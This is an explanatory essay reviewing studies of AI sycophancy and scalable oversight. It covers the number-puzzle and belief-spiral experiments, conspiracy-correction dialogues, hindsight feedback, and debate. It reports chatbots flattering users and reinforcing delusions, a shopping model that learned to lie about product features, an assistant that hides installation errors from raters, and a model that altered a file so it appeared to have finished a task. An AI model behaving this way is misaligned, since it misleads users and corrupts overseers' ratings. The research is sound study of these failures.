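Researchers who test for sycophancy usually measure a model's answers. To learn how those answers affect people, they have to measure people's beliefs before and after a conversation. If the conversation strengthens a false belief, the person's next request will be based on that stronger false belief, which is the feedback route of magnification. A conversation can also weaken a false belief, because the chatbot may have facts that the person lacks.

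### The 2-4-6 puzzle

In 1960 the psychologist P. C. Wason asked people to discover a hidden rule about groups of three numbers, and gave them 2-4-6 as an example. Many guessed something like "even numbers that go up by two" and tested the guess with groups such as 8-10-12, which also fitted the rule. The rule was only that the numbers increase, so people would have learned more from trying 1-2-3, which fits the rule but not the guess.

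Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, changed the puzzle so that a chatbot supplied the new examples. This time the rule was that all three numbers must be even. They recruited 557 people online. Each person saw 2-4-6, typed a guess at the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, then showed another three numbers, and the person guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all. Batista and Griffiths divided participants into five groups and gave the chatbot different instructions for each.

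| What the chatbot did | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed random even numbers from a list fixed in advance | 29.5% |
| Showed even numbers that contradicted the guess, such as 2-8-14 for "goes up by two" | 14.1% |
| Praised the person's thinking, with no instructions about which numbers to show | 11.8% |
| Showed even numbers that fitted the guess, such as 8-10-12 | 8.4% |
| Behaved as usual, with no instructions beyond running the puzzle | 5.9% |

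People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as people who used the default chatbot. Their confidence in their guesses also fell by an average of 56.8 points between the first round and the third. Examples chosen to contradict the guess lowered confidence by 20.6 points. Examples chosen to fit the guess raised it by 9.5 points, and the default chatbot raised it by 5.4, although 94 per cent of its users' answers were wrong. Most people who saw random examples also failed to find the rule, but they had good reason to know their guesses were wrong.

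Praise alone seems to have done less damage than one might expect. Users of the enthusiastic chatbot found the rule about twice as often as users of the default chatbot, though in groups of about a hundred people this means a dozen successes rather than half a dozen. The choice of examples probably mattered more than the tone.

Some of these comparisons are weak. Batista and Griffiths had predicted that people would find the rule less often with examples that fitted their guess than with examples that contradicted it. The difference went that way but could be due to chance (p = 0.143). People did worse with the default chatbot than with the contradicting one, but the result was only narrowly significant, in a test for a difference in that direction alone (p = 0.043). The gap between random examples and the default chatbot is much too large to be chance, but that comparison was exploratory,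 not one of their registered predictions.

People also dropped out at different rates. In the group with random examples, 16.1 per cent never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 per cent of those whose examples fitted their guess. Those who left may have been the most confused, which could distort the confidence figures but is unlikely to explain the gap in discovery rates. Even if 16 per cent of the random group had quit and all of them would have failed, the group's success rate would still be about 25 per cent.

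The task is also artificial. It took about five minutes, and participants had no emotional stake in the answer and no other way to check their guesses. Batista and Griffiths say the effect could be weaker for political or social beliefs, because people hold them more firmly, or stronger, because developers train models to avoid giving offence on those subjects.

### How true examples can mislead

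The examples that fitted people's guesses also fitted the rule, so the chatbot showed people nothing false. It misled them because they were wrong about how it had chosen the examples.

A smaller version of the puzzle, which uses only the numbers from 1 to 20 and allows repeats, shows how much this matters. In it, 8 groups fit the narrow rule (even numbers going up by two), and 1,000 fit the broad rule (any three even numbers in any order). Someone who assumes that the chatbot picks at random from the groups that fit the rule will think that 8-10-12 had a 1 in 8 chance under the narrow rule and a 1 in 1,000 chance under the broad one. By Bayes' rule, seeing 8-10-12 multiplies that person's odds in favour of the narrow rule by 125.

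But a chatbot that picks examples to fit the guess would show 8-10-12 whichever of the two rules was true, so the example is not evidence for either one and should not change the odds. A random example such as 14-6-20 would have eliminated the narrow rule.

Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this result. Let $h^*$ be the user's guess, which they draw from their beliefs after seeing the first data, $d_0$. An agreeable chatbot then draws its next example, $d_1$, from the examples one would expect if $h^*$ were true. Averaged over the possible guesses and examples, the user's belief in any hypothesis $h$ stays the same:

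$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\right] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

Suppose everyone gives the right answer a probability of 40 per cent, so that 40 per cent of people guess it. If the chatbot keeps supplying examples that fit each person's first guess, everyone becomes nearly certain of their guess, but still only 40 per cent are right. If the chatbot instead drew examples from the real world, ignoring the guess, everyone who had considered the right answer would eventually accept it.

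In the proof, users update correctly on each example, given their false belief that the chatbot chose it independently of their guess. The proof doesn't assume that they are lazy or want their guess to be right. People who look mainly for evidence that supports their beliefs may do even worse.

### A simulation of belief spirals

In early 2025 an accountant named Eugene Torres, who had no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites his case and the Human Line Project's count of almost 300 similar ones. Such reports have no comparison group, so they can't show how often chatbots cause delusions. Chandra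 and colleagues asked whether sycophancy alone could cause such a spiral in someone who reasons perfectly.

Their imaginary user is unsure whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts at 50 per cent for each. In the simulation, vaccines are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she thinks it 60 per cent likely that vaccines are dangerous, she has a 60 per cent chance of saying so.
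2. The chatbot privately collects two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3 in 5 chance of supporting the truth and a 2 in 5 chance of supporting the falsehood.
3. The chatbot decides what to report. With probability $\pi$, the *sycophancy rate*, it reports whatever most strengthens the opinion she has just stated, and makes it up if necessary. Otherwise, it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it accurately.
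4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial, and the next round begins.

The chatbot doesn't know whether vaccines are safe and isn't trying to convince her of either answer. It only supports whatever she said last.

Because a piece of evidence is more likely to support the truth than the falsehood, each report that vaccines are dangerous multiplies her odds in favour of that belief by

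$$\frac{3/5}{2/5} = 1.5$$

A report that they are safe divides the odds by the same amount. To be 99 per cent sure of the falsehood, she needs odds of 99 to 1. If she starts from even odds, she needs twelve more reports for the falsehood than against it, which give odds of about 130 to 1. Eleven give about 86 to 1.

That hardly ever happens with an impartial chatbot. Its reports favour the truth three times in five, so the chance that the falsehood ever gets twelve reports ahead is $(2/3)^{12}$, or about 0.8 per cent. An agreeable chatbot changes this because the user's belief affects what she says, which affects what she hears. One confirming report raises her belief in the falsehood from 50 to 60 per cent, and a second raises it to 69 per cent. Each makes her more likely to state the falsehood again and have it confirmed.

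Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each sycophancy rate from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They called a spiral "catastrophic" if the user became at least 99 per cent sure of the falsehood. Even at a rate of 0.1, such spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. At a rate of 1, half the users spiralled into the falsehood, and the other half became just as sure of the truth without any better evidence.

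They also simulated a chatbot that made up claims at random rather than to suit the user. It misled some users too, but at every rate above zero it misled fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did. Its made-up claims didn't depend on what the user believed, so an early mistake didn't tend to grow.

### Facts and warnings as remedies

One remedy tested was a chatbot that never states anything false but can still choose which of its two pieces of evidence to mention. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, it can support her unless both pieces favour safety, which happens 36 per cent of the time. So she gets evidence for the falsehood in 64 per cent of its sycophantic replies, compared with 40 per cent from an impartial chatbot. For instance, it might tell her about a child's severe reaction to a flu shot and leave out a new study that found no link between vaccines and autism.

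Restricting the chatbot to facts made spirals less common but did not eliminate them. Suppose a user has become so sure of the falsehood that she states it every time. If the chatbot can invent evidence, most of what she hears will support her once the sycophancy rate exceeds one sixth. If it can state only facts, that threshold rises to about 42 per cent, which is why the restriction helps. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate of 50 to 70 per cent for the models of that time, which is above both thresholds but only a rough guide to how real models behave in a long conversation.

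Another remedy was to tell the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic. She began by treating every sycophancy rate as equally likely, then used the chatbot's replies to infer both how sycophantic it was and whether vaccines were safe. With the warning, she spiralled much less often. She detected a very sycophantic chatbot most easily, so the danger fell once the rate reached about 0.6. At rates between 0.1 and 0.5, she still spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot, because she correctly inferred that the chatbot was sometimes informative and kept learning from it.

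The remaining risk is small for a user who is right on average about how sycophantic chatbots are. Someone who reasons correctly from correct assumptions should be wrong only about once in every hundred times they are 99 per cent sure. In this model, that means catastrophic spirals occur in at most about 1 in 99 conversations, averaged over all the rates of sycophancy the user considers possible. Chandra and colleagues point out that a small risk still matters at scale, quoting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that 0.1 per cent of a billion users is a million people.

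Combining the two remedies also left some risk. With an informed user, a sycophantic chatbot restricted to facts caused more spirals than one that could make things up. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selected facts are harder to recognise as flattery. Someone who checks every claim will catch an invented study but will find nothing wrong with a true story about a rare reaction. To notice the selection, they would need to know what the chatbot had left out.

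### What ideal reasoners can tell us about people

The simulation shows that a spiral doesn't require a foolish or mentally ill user. Chandra and colleagues could also isolate sycophancy as the cause by changing its rate and keeping everything else the same. In real conversations, a person's isolation, lack of sleep or drug use may change along with their use of a chatbot.

We can't use the simulation to estimate how many people will spiral. The simulated user starts with no opinion, discusses one yes-or-no question for a hundred rounds, treats every report as fresh evidence of equal strength and never talks to a doctor. Someone who starts out 99 per cent sure that vaccines are safe would need a net 23 reports against safety to become 99 per cent sure of the opposite, while the simulated user needs only 12. That person would also rarely say that vaccines are dangerous, so an agreeable chatbot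 would mostly reinforce their true belief.

Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people can resist a sycophantic chatbot. That seems too strong for the user who thinks the chatbot is impartial, because someone who ignores everything chatbots say would be safer than this user despite reasoning less well. The claim is more convincing for the informed user, who has an accurate picture of the chatbot and uses it well. Some real people do worse than the informed user. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed that he had made a mathematical discovery, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral. Studies that Chandra and colleagues cite found that some people who notice sycophancy become sceptical, while others accept it or even like it.

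### Conversations about people's own opinions

Experiments with real opinions also find that agreement increases certainty. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025, summarised by Batista and Griffiths) found that people held more extreme attitudes, and were more certain of them, after brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot. They also rated themselves as more intelligent, more empathetic and "better than average". They rated the sycophantic answers as higher quality and were more willing to use the chatbot again, which Rathje and colleagues call a "perverse incentive".

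These results are only indirect evidence about factual error, because an attitude can become more extreme without becoming less accurate. The same is true of another result from the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, reported in United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket*, that sycophantic advice on personal conflicts made people less willing to apologise or seek a reconciliation. But the self-ratings of intelligence in the study by Rathje and colleagues do involve a factual question, and a short conversation with a chatbot gives people no reason to think they have become more intelligent.

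### Conversations that weaken false beliefs

Chatbots can also talk people out of false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a sentence, and each person rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Sixty per cent of the believers in the first study then discussed the theory with the model, which was instructed to "very effectively persuade" them that the theory was wrong and was given their reasons so that it could answer them directly. The others discussed a neutral topic. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI, and the conversations had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average.

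In the original analysis, the conversations lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the neutral ones did. Belief fell by about 21 per cent, compared with 1 per cent in the control group. A second study, which changed how the researchers asked about conspiracy theories, found a difference of 12.3 points. The researchers contacted people from the first study again after ten days and after two months and found no significant return of the belief. Even assuming that the 14 per cent who didn't reply had gone back to their original belief, the difference was still 12.7 points.

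The effect was smaller (about 6 points) but still statistically significant for people who considered the theory extremely important to their view of the world. Belief in conspiracy theories not mentioned in the conversation fell by about 3 points. These results count against the view that people hold such beliefs mainly to satisfy psychological needs and that evidence therefore cannot change their minds.

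In September 2026 Costello and colleagues published corrected data, which reduced the number of people in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. The corrected summary still reports a reduction in belief of about 20 per cent that lasts for two months.

A fall of 20 per cent leaves most of the belief in place. In the first study, 27.4 per cent of people ended below the midpoint of the scale, so nearly three quarters still leaned towards their theory. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton welcomes the study but argues that the needs that drew people to these theories remain. He compares a conspiracy theory to junk food that leaves you hungry. If he is right, people who lose one theory may pick up another, although belief in unrelated theories also fell slightly, which suggests they didn't do so straight away.

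Later experiments repeated the result under other conditions. *Just the facts* varied the conversations in eight ways among 1,297 people and found that the effect survived most of the changes. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations also work when people think they are talking to a human. All three members of the original team worked on that study. A separate group at Radboud University and the University of Erfurt found that chatbots also reduced belief in conspiracy theories about health. Their paper, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), concluded that chatbots succeed despite people knowing that they are talking to an AI.

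### What decides the direction

The chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories was one-sided too. It selected evidence to support a conclusion, and it moved people towards the truth because researchers had told it to argue against theories that are mostly false. Costello and colleagues didn't test whether it would have been equally persuasive in favour of such a theory. They also had no group that discussed a conspiracy theory with a chatbot that hadn't been told to refute it, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a believer talks to an ordinary chatbot.

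The number puzzle gives better evidence on what makes the difference, because all five groups used the same model, GPT-5.1. People learned most when the examples didn't depend on their guesses, and the model's usual behaviour worked about as badly as deliberately confirming those guesses. Batista and Griffiths list several possible reasons for that behaviour, including training on approval and, more simply, that the model treated each guess as a request for examples of it.

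Fewer flattering replies would not necessarily fix this. OpenAI has said that GPT-5 reduced sycophantic replies from 14.5 per cent to less than 6 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking*. Yet the default behaviour of GPT-5.1, a later model, still left people more confident in wrong answers. A test for flattery or false statements would not flag a reply such as 8-10-12.

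A simple instruction can make a large difference to a chatbot's more obvious agreement with delusions. The French technology site Clubic describes a study by Lorenzo de la Loza and Vijay Madisetti of the Georgia Institute of Technology, published in *ACM AI Letters* on 30 September 2026. They ran 1,280 simulated conversations with eight models, using 16 scenarios in which a user expresses increasingly delusional beliefs. The scenarios come from *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025). Clubic reports that models in that earlier study made no attempt to redirect the user in 40 per cent of cases.

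De la Loza and Madisetti added a line to the system prompt telling models not to endorse a user's claims merely to be agreeable. Confirmation of delusions fell by 73.8 per cent. The reduction was 77 per cent when they also had the models check each answer for sycophantic agreement before sending it. Almost all of the benefit therefore came from the first instruction, which also requires less computation. No real people took part, so the study did not test whether the improved answers would improve anyone's beliefs.

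Models also differ in how they respond to false beliefs when they have no special instructions. For *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), psychologists and psychiatrists in New York and London invented a user called Lee, who gradually comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation. Futurism's *Certain Chatbots Vastly Worse For AI Psychosis, Study Finds* reports that GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro Preview were high-risk. When Lee said that his reflection had done something wrong, GPT-4o treated the idea as true. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 restrained the delusions. Luke Nicholls, the lead author, concludes that developers can prevent this kind of reinforcement. Companies have since released newer models, so these rankings are already dated.

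Which part of a message the chatbot agrees with also matters. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) distinguishes comforting a user from accepting the user's premises without challenge. Models that had accepted the premises for at least four turns in a row averaged 0.603 on a score for safety interventions when users were distressed but not deluded, and 0.239 when users were deluded. This is a correlation, but a plausible explanation is that a chatbot can give sound help based on "I can't cope with my job", whereas accepting "my colleagues are transmitting thoughts to me" leads every later answer astray. A chatbot can question the second belief and still be kind to the person who holds it.

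Developers can overcorrect for sycophancy. Every user in the 16 scenarios is deluded, so a model that disputed everything users said would score very well. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that methods for reducing sycophancy can also make a model worse at revising its answers when it should. A model trained never to concede would not help a user who has spotted a real mistake, and it would talk people out of true beliefs when its own information was wrong.

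The effect of a correction also depends on what people think of the chatbot. In the conspiracy experiments, people who had more trust in AI and public institutions changed their beliefs more. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested this with common misconceptions about economics. ChatGPT argued for the view that most academic economists hold, and it was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. But trust also makes an agreeable chatbot more dangerous, since the simulated user spiralled most often when she thought its reports were impartial. Warning people about chatbots in general may therefore protect them from flattery but also make them harder to correct.

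## Informing the people whose ratings train the system

In 2017, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by having people rate videos of its attempts. Some raters approved attempts in which the hand was only in front of the ball, because the hand seemed to be holding it on screen. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* describes this case and several later ones. In one, a simulated overseer could not tell whether an AI had reached a diamond or a ghost, and the AI learned to approach the ghost. In another, a language model changed a file without the evaluator's knowledge, so that it appeared to have completed a checklist.

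A second camera would have shown the people rating the robot hand that it hadn't grasped the ball as they wanted. Raters who can't see what happened need a better view, or someone who can allow for what they missed. A camera wouldn't help someone who has just asked a chatbot how much of a supplement to take, because they can already read the whole answer but don't know how they will feel in a month. When raters can't foresee the outcome, they need to wait for it or get a good forecast of it.

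### Rating advice after the outcome

The thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI used in training GPT-4o usually come straight after an answer, before the user has acted on it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that such ratings reward a system for raising people's expectations. They propose *hindsight feedback*, a rating that someone gives after seeing the real or simulated result of following the advice.

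In the notation used earlier, suppose a person leaves a conversation with beliefs $p$ and plans to do $a$. If they rate the advice immediately, they can only judge it by its *foresight value*, $V_p(a)$, what they expect to get from it. If they wait, they learn the true state of the world, $s^*$, and can judge it by its *hindsight value*, $u(a,s^*)$.

A system can raise the foresight value by recommending a better act, or by changing $p$ so that the person expects more from a bad one. Changing $p$ is often easier, since it takes only a confident false statement. But $p$ does not appear in the hindsight value. Someone who has the wrong television at home will not rate it by what they believed in the shop, so the system gains nothing by having misled them, though it can still improve its rating by recommending a better act.

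One shopper in the experiments wants a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on offer has it. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings tells the shopper that options A and C have it. A chatbot trained on hindsight feedback says that none of them do. Suppose that getting the right television is worth 1 to the shopper, getting the wrong one −1 and buying nothing 0.

| Chatbot's answer | Value the shopper expects | Value the shopper gets |
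|---|---|---|
| "A and C have 8K" | 1 | −1 |
| "None of them has 8K" | 0 | 0 |

If raters choose between the two answers by the softmax rule, with $\alpha = 1$, they prefer the false answer 73 per cent of the time when they rate immediately and 27 per cent when they rate after delivery. Although the shopper's taste in televisions is the same in both cases, training on the immediate ratings teaches the chatbot to lie, and training on the later ones teaches it to tell the truth.

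Making people live with bad advice to collect their ratings would be slow, and with medical advice it would be unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the outcome. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot, decides what to buy, and gives a rating only after the system reports whether the purchase meets the customer's requirement.

### What happened to the shoppers

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping test, each product had a price and eight features, such as a television's resolution or refresh rate. The listing marked each feature as present, absent or unspecified. Only the chatbot could see the listing, so customers had to ask.

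The researchers scored each conversation by its *true utility* for the customer:

- Buying nothing scored 0.
- Buying a product without the required feature scored −1.
- Buying a product with the feature scored 1 if the customer did not care about price.
- If the customer did care, a product with the feature scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid.

For example, one shopper wanted the cheapest 8K television. Options A and C both had 8K, and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Option B cost $1,010, but its listing didn't give a resolution. Buying C scores 1, and buying A scores 1,438 ÷ 1,860, or about 0.77. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the shopper that B had 8K, and the shopper bought it.

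A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers. It talked to the chatbots, chose what to buy and compared the service at two shops. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each of two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and used 10,000 per model for training. They used two common training methods, *proximal policy optimization* (PPO) and *direct preference optimization* (DPO). In PPO, the model keeps producing new answers, and a reward model scores them. DPO trains the model on a fixed set of comparisons. The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with customer satisfaction rescaled to the same −1 to 1 range as utility.

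| Training method | When the customer rated | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After learning about the purchase | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After learning about the purchase | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell. By the end, customers were giving the PPO chatbot nearly five stars out of five, although they would have been better off buying nothing. Of the four chatbots, the one with the highest satisfaction served customers worst.

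PPO did significantly more damage than DPO with the same kind of rating, as one would expect from stronger optimisation of a mistaken target. One likely reason is that a model trained with PPO keeps trying new answers, so it has more chances to find ones that mislead raters.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to use the Llama-3-8B chatbots in ten of the shopping scenarios, with ten people per chatbot in each scenario. People who used the hindsight-trained chatbot made better purchases, and rated it higher once they knew what they had bought. Participants shopped for an assigned product with imaginary money, and chose from a short menu of questions with answers the researchers had generated in advance. The study therefore shows that the false claims deceive real people as well as simulated ones, but it doesn't show how often people would catch them in a free conversation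 about something they cared about.

Training on immediate ratings also did damage outside shopping. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw false answers from people and models, the hindsight-trained model did better than the one trained on immediate ratings, though neither had trained on anything like it. HaluEval tests whether a model can spot invented information. Llama-3-8B was originally right about 57 per cent of the time on question answering and 58 per cent on summaries. Training on immediate ratings lowered these figures to 50 and 51 per cent, while hindsight training raised them slightly, to 58 and 60 per cent. The benefit of hindsight feedback on this test was therefore mostly in avoiding the harm from immediate ratings.

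### Where hindsight fails

The shopping experiment is an easy test of simulated hindsight because the television's resolution was already fixed when the customer gave their rating. A rater with the product listing could have caught the lie at once, without any simulation. The results show that raters do better when they know the relevant facts, but they are weaker evidence about advice whose effects nobody yet knows, where raters most need hindsight.

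Customers in the main experiments also learned only about the product they bought, which Liang and colleagues call *partial hindsight*. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot told the customer that only A was suitable. The customer bought A, found that the racks adjusted and had no reason to complain, though the purchase scored only 0.81. *Oracle hindsight*, which tells customers about every product, would have revealed that B also had adjustable racks, but it requires someone to know how the alternatives would have turned out.

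Informing raters is much harder outside a shop. Someone with a cold who takes antibiotics on a chatbot's advice will probably be well within a week or so. They would have recovered without the tablets too, but they haven't seen that happen, so they may well give the advice five stars. Waiting for the outcome before collecting ratings would then strengthen the error. To rate the advice correctly, the person would need to see a second simulation in which they took nothing.

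Outcomes can also arrive too late. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight ratings approach the ideal ones as raters see more of the future. Suppose each time step is worth between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and each counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the step before. If the rater sees the outcome up to step $N$, the part they haven't seen can change the difference between two pieces of advice by at most

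$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

If each step is a month worth between 0 and 1, and $\gamma = 0.9$, the whole future is worth at most 10. Up to 2.5 of this is still unseen at month 12, and up to 0.2 at month 36. If $\gamma = 0.99$, the whole future is worth at most 100, and up to 69 is still unseen at month 36. Three years of results can therefore settle whether a diet was good advice for someone who cares mainly about the near future, but they settle little for someone who cares almost as much about their health in old age.

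A simulator can look further ahead, but it may be wrong. According to Liang and colleagues, the benefit of hindsight holds even if the AI's own model of the world supplies the outcomes. This is true when a system predicts a bad result but promises a good one, because its own forecast will expose the false promise. But hindsight simulation corrects the system's target, not its factual errors. If the simulator also predicts that more of a supplement is always better, it will show the rater a person thriving on twenty units, and the rating will reward advice that actually leaves that person worse off by 20.

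Some evidence suggests that the simulator doesn't need to be very accurate. Llama-2-7B simulated outcomes less accurately than the larger model, but when it did the simulating itself, PPO training still reached a true utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator and −0.71 for immediate ratings. In the shop, though, outcomes depended only on whether a product had a feature. Forecasting the effects of a career change or a new tax is far harder, and people who have seen the same results may still disagree about whether they were good.

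Models also played the customers throughout training. To check them, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten training scenarios. In all ten, the simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority of people, and its purchases matched people's 95 per cent of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, and all were about shopping, where a customer's wants are fairly obvious.

### When raters see only part of what happened

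A different problem arises when raters cannot see what a system did, and it has grown as systems do more of their work out of sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that ChatGPT's users rate answers that draw on web pages the users have never seen.

Their main example is an assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log of messages. If an installation fails, the assistant can redirect the error message so that it never reaches the log. When the log has no message about the software, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped that installation or tried, failed and hid the error.

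The following values are invented. Skipping the installation is worth 0, a failure that the user can see is worth −2 and a hidden failure, which is harder to repair, is worth −4. A rater who sees a clean log and gives a probability of $h$ to a hidden failure values it at

$$h \times (-4) + (1-h) \times 0 = -4h$$

If $h$ is 0.2, the rater values the clean log at −0.8, higher than the −2 for a visible error. The rater therefore prefers the hidden failure, and the assistant learns from training to hide errors. Only a rater who thinks a hidden failure is more likely than not would rate the clean log low enough to prevent this.

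Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when a system gets a higher rating by making raters overestimate it more. No one has to intend the deception, because training reinforces whatever looks good to raters.

Telling raters to be more suspicious can cause the opposite problem. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message in the log unless the assistant chooses to add a long, detailed report, which the user would rather not read. A rater who is too suspicious assumes that silence means the assistant did nothing, so the assistant learns to produce the report every time. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, and compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole of a weekly one-hour meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss the next week's work.

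They prove that, when each situation always looks the same to the rater, a system that earns the best ratings without behaving in the best way must be inflating, overjustifying or both, compared with the best behaviour. A rater who knew exactly how the system tends to behave, and reasoned flawlessly, would prevent both, because they could work out its average result and rate it correctly without observing it. Real raters don't have this knowledge, which is why they are rating the system.

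### Correcting the ratings for what raters believed

If developers cannot show raters everything, they might work out what the raters believed and interpret the ratings accordingly. For example, a rater might approve the robot hand thinking it is holding the ball, when the hand is only hovering in front of the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes that a developer who knows what the rater believed should count the approval as evidence that grasping the ball is good, and not as evidence for hovering.

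Lang and colleagues tried a version of this on the two software examples, with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary training failed in all four cases they report. Training that took the rater's beliefs into account found the best behaviour in three, although they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the assistant still hid its errors.

It failed because knowing a rater's beliefs doesn't always reveal what they value. A successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages. Suppose the rater thinks the two equally likely and values what they see at 6. If $x$ is the value of a success with error messages on, and $y$ the value of a success with them off, the rating shows only that

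$$\frac{x+y}{2} = 6$$

The rating is consistent with $x = y = 6$, but also with $x = 0$ and $y = 12$, and a system that settled on the second pair would switch off error messages whenever it could. More ratings of the same kind cannot rule this out. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which a system that accounts for the rater's beliefs, but chooses wrongly among the values that fit the ratings, does worse than one trained in the ordinary way.

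The original method also requires a probability for every possible sequence of events behind what the rater sees. Nobody thinks like that about a log of several thousand lines. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* uses *features* instead, meaning general properties that a person cares about, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. If $\epsilon(o)_i$ is how strongly the rater believes feature $i$ to be present in observation $o$, and $R_i$ is how much they value that feature, their rating is

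$$\sum_i \epsilon(o)_i\, R_i$$

To score what really happened, the developer keeps the same values $R_i$ and replaces the believed features with the actual ones.

Suppose a rater cares whether the hand grasps the ball and whether it moves smoothly. The rater gives a jerky attempt 10 and a smooth one 12, believing both times that the hand grasped the ball. A developer who knows these beliefs can infer that grasping is worth 10 and smoothness 2. If the hand in the smooth attempt actually stopped in front of the ball, that attempt is worth only 2, although the rater gave it 12. But if the rater had seen only smooth attempts that looked like grasps, the developer would know only that the two features together were worth 12. The paper calls a model of the raters' beliefs *complete* when those beliefs vary enough across what the raters see for the developer to work out the value of every combination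 of features that could really occur.

For this correction to work, the developer must know three things that the rater does not tell them:

- what the rater believed on seeing each video or log, which differs from one person to another;
- how the rater turns beliefs and values into a rating;
- what the system really did, since there is otherwise nothing to correct the belief against.

Developers cannot infer raters' beliefs from the ratings alone, because they would again have to separate what people want from what they believe. However, Lang and colleagues prove that a slightly wrong model of a rater's beliefs leads to only a slightly wrong estimate of the rater's values, provided the ratings would be enough to identify those values if that model were exactly right.

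The later paper also relaxes the first requirement. The developer's model of the rater's beliefs need not be exact if it can represent every set of values and ratings that the true beliefs allow. The paper suggests building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may already contain something close to the features people think in. The proposal is theoretical, and the paper does not test it experimentally.

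Giving raters better information usually works better than correcting their ratings for what they couldn't see. Lang and colleagues suggest giving raters a full view of some cases, at higher cost, and a partial view of the rest. They also suggest letting raters ask the system what it did. That helps only if the system answers truthfully, and a system that learned to hide error messages may also learn to hide them when raters ask.

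### Two advisers instead of one

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that when a rater cannot trust one AI's account, a second AI should challenge it. The two AIs argue for opposing answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do, and each is rewarded for winning. If one tells a shopper that a television has 8K resolution, the other can quote the listing, which gives it as 4K. The shopper can then see which claim survived the challenge without knowing anything about televisions. The proposal rests on the hope that it is harder to lie convincingly than to expose a lie.

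The first test used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4 per cent of the digits when the pixels were picked at random, and 88.9 per cent when two debaters took turns choosing them, each trying to support a different digit. The debaters could show only true pixels. The vaccine simulation showed that one adviser can mislead even a perfect reasoner by selecting true facts, but here an opponent could reveal what the first debater had left out.

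Later experiments used questions about stories that only the debaters could read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people served as both debaters and judges. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate, and 74 per cent after *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the debaters. Human judges chose correctly 60 per cent of the time when they saw only the question and two possible answers, and 88 per cent after a debate. For judges that were weaker language models, the figures were 48 and 76 per cent. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which is encouraging because training a single adviser to be persuasive tends to make judges less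 accurate.

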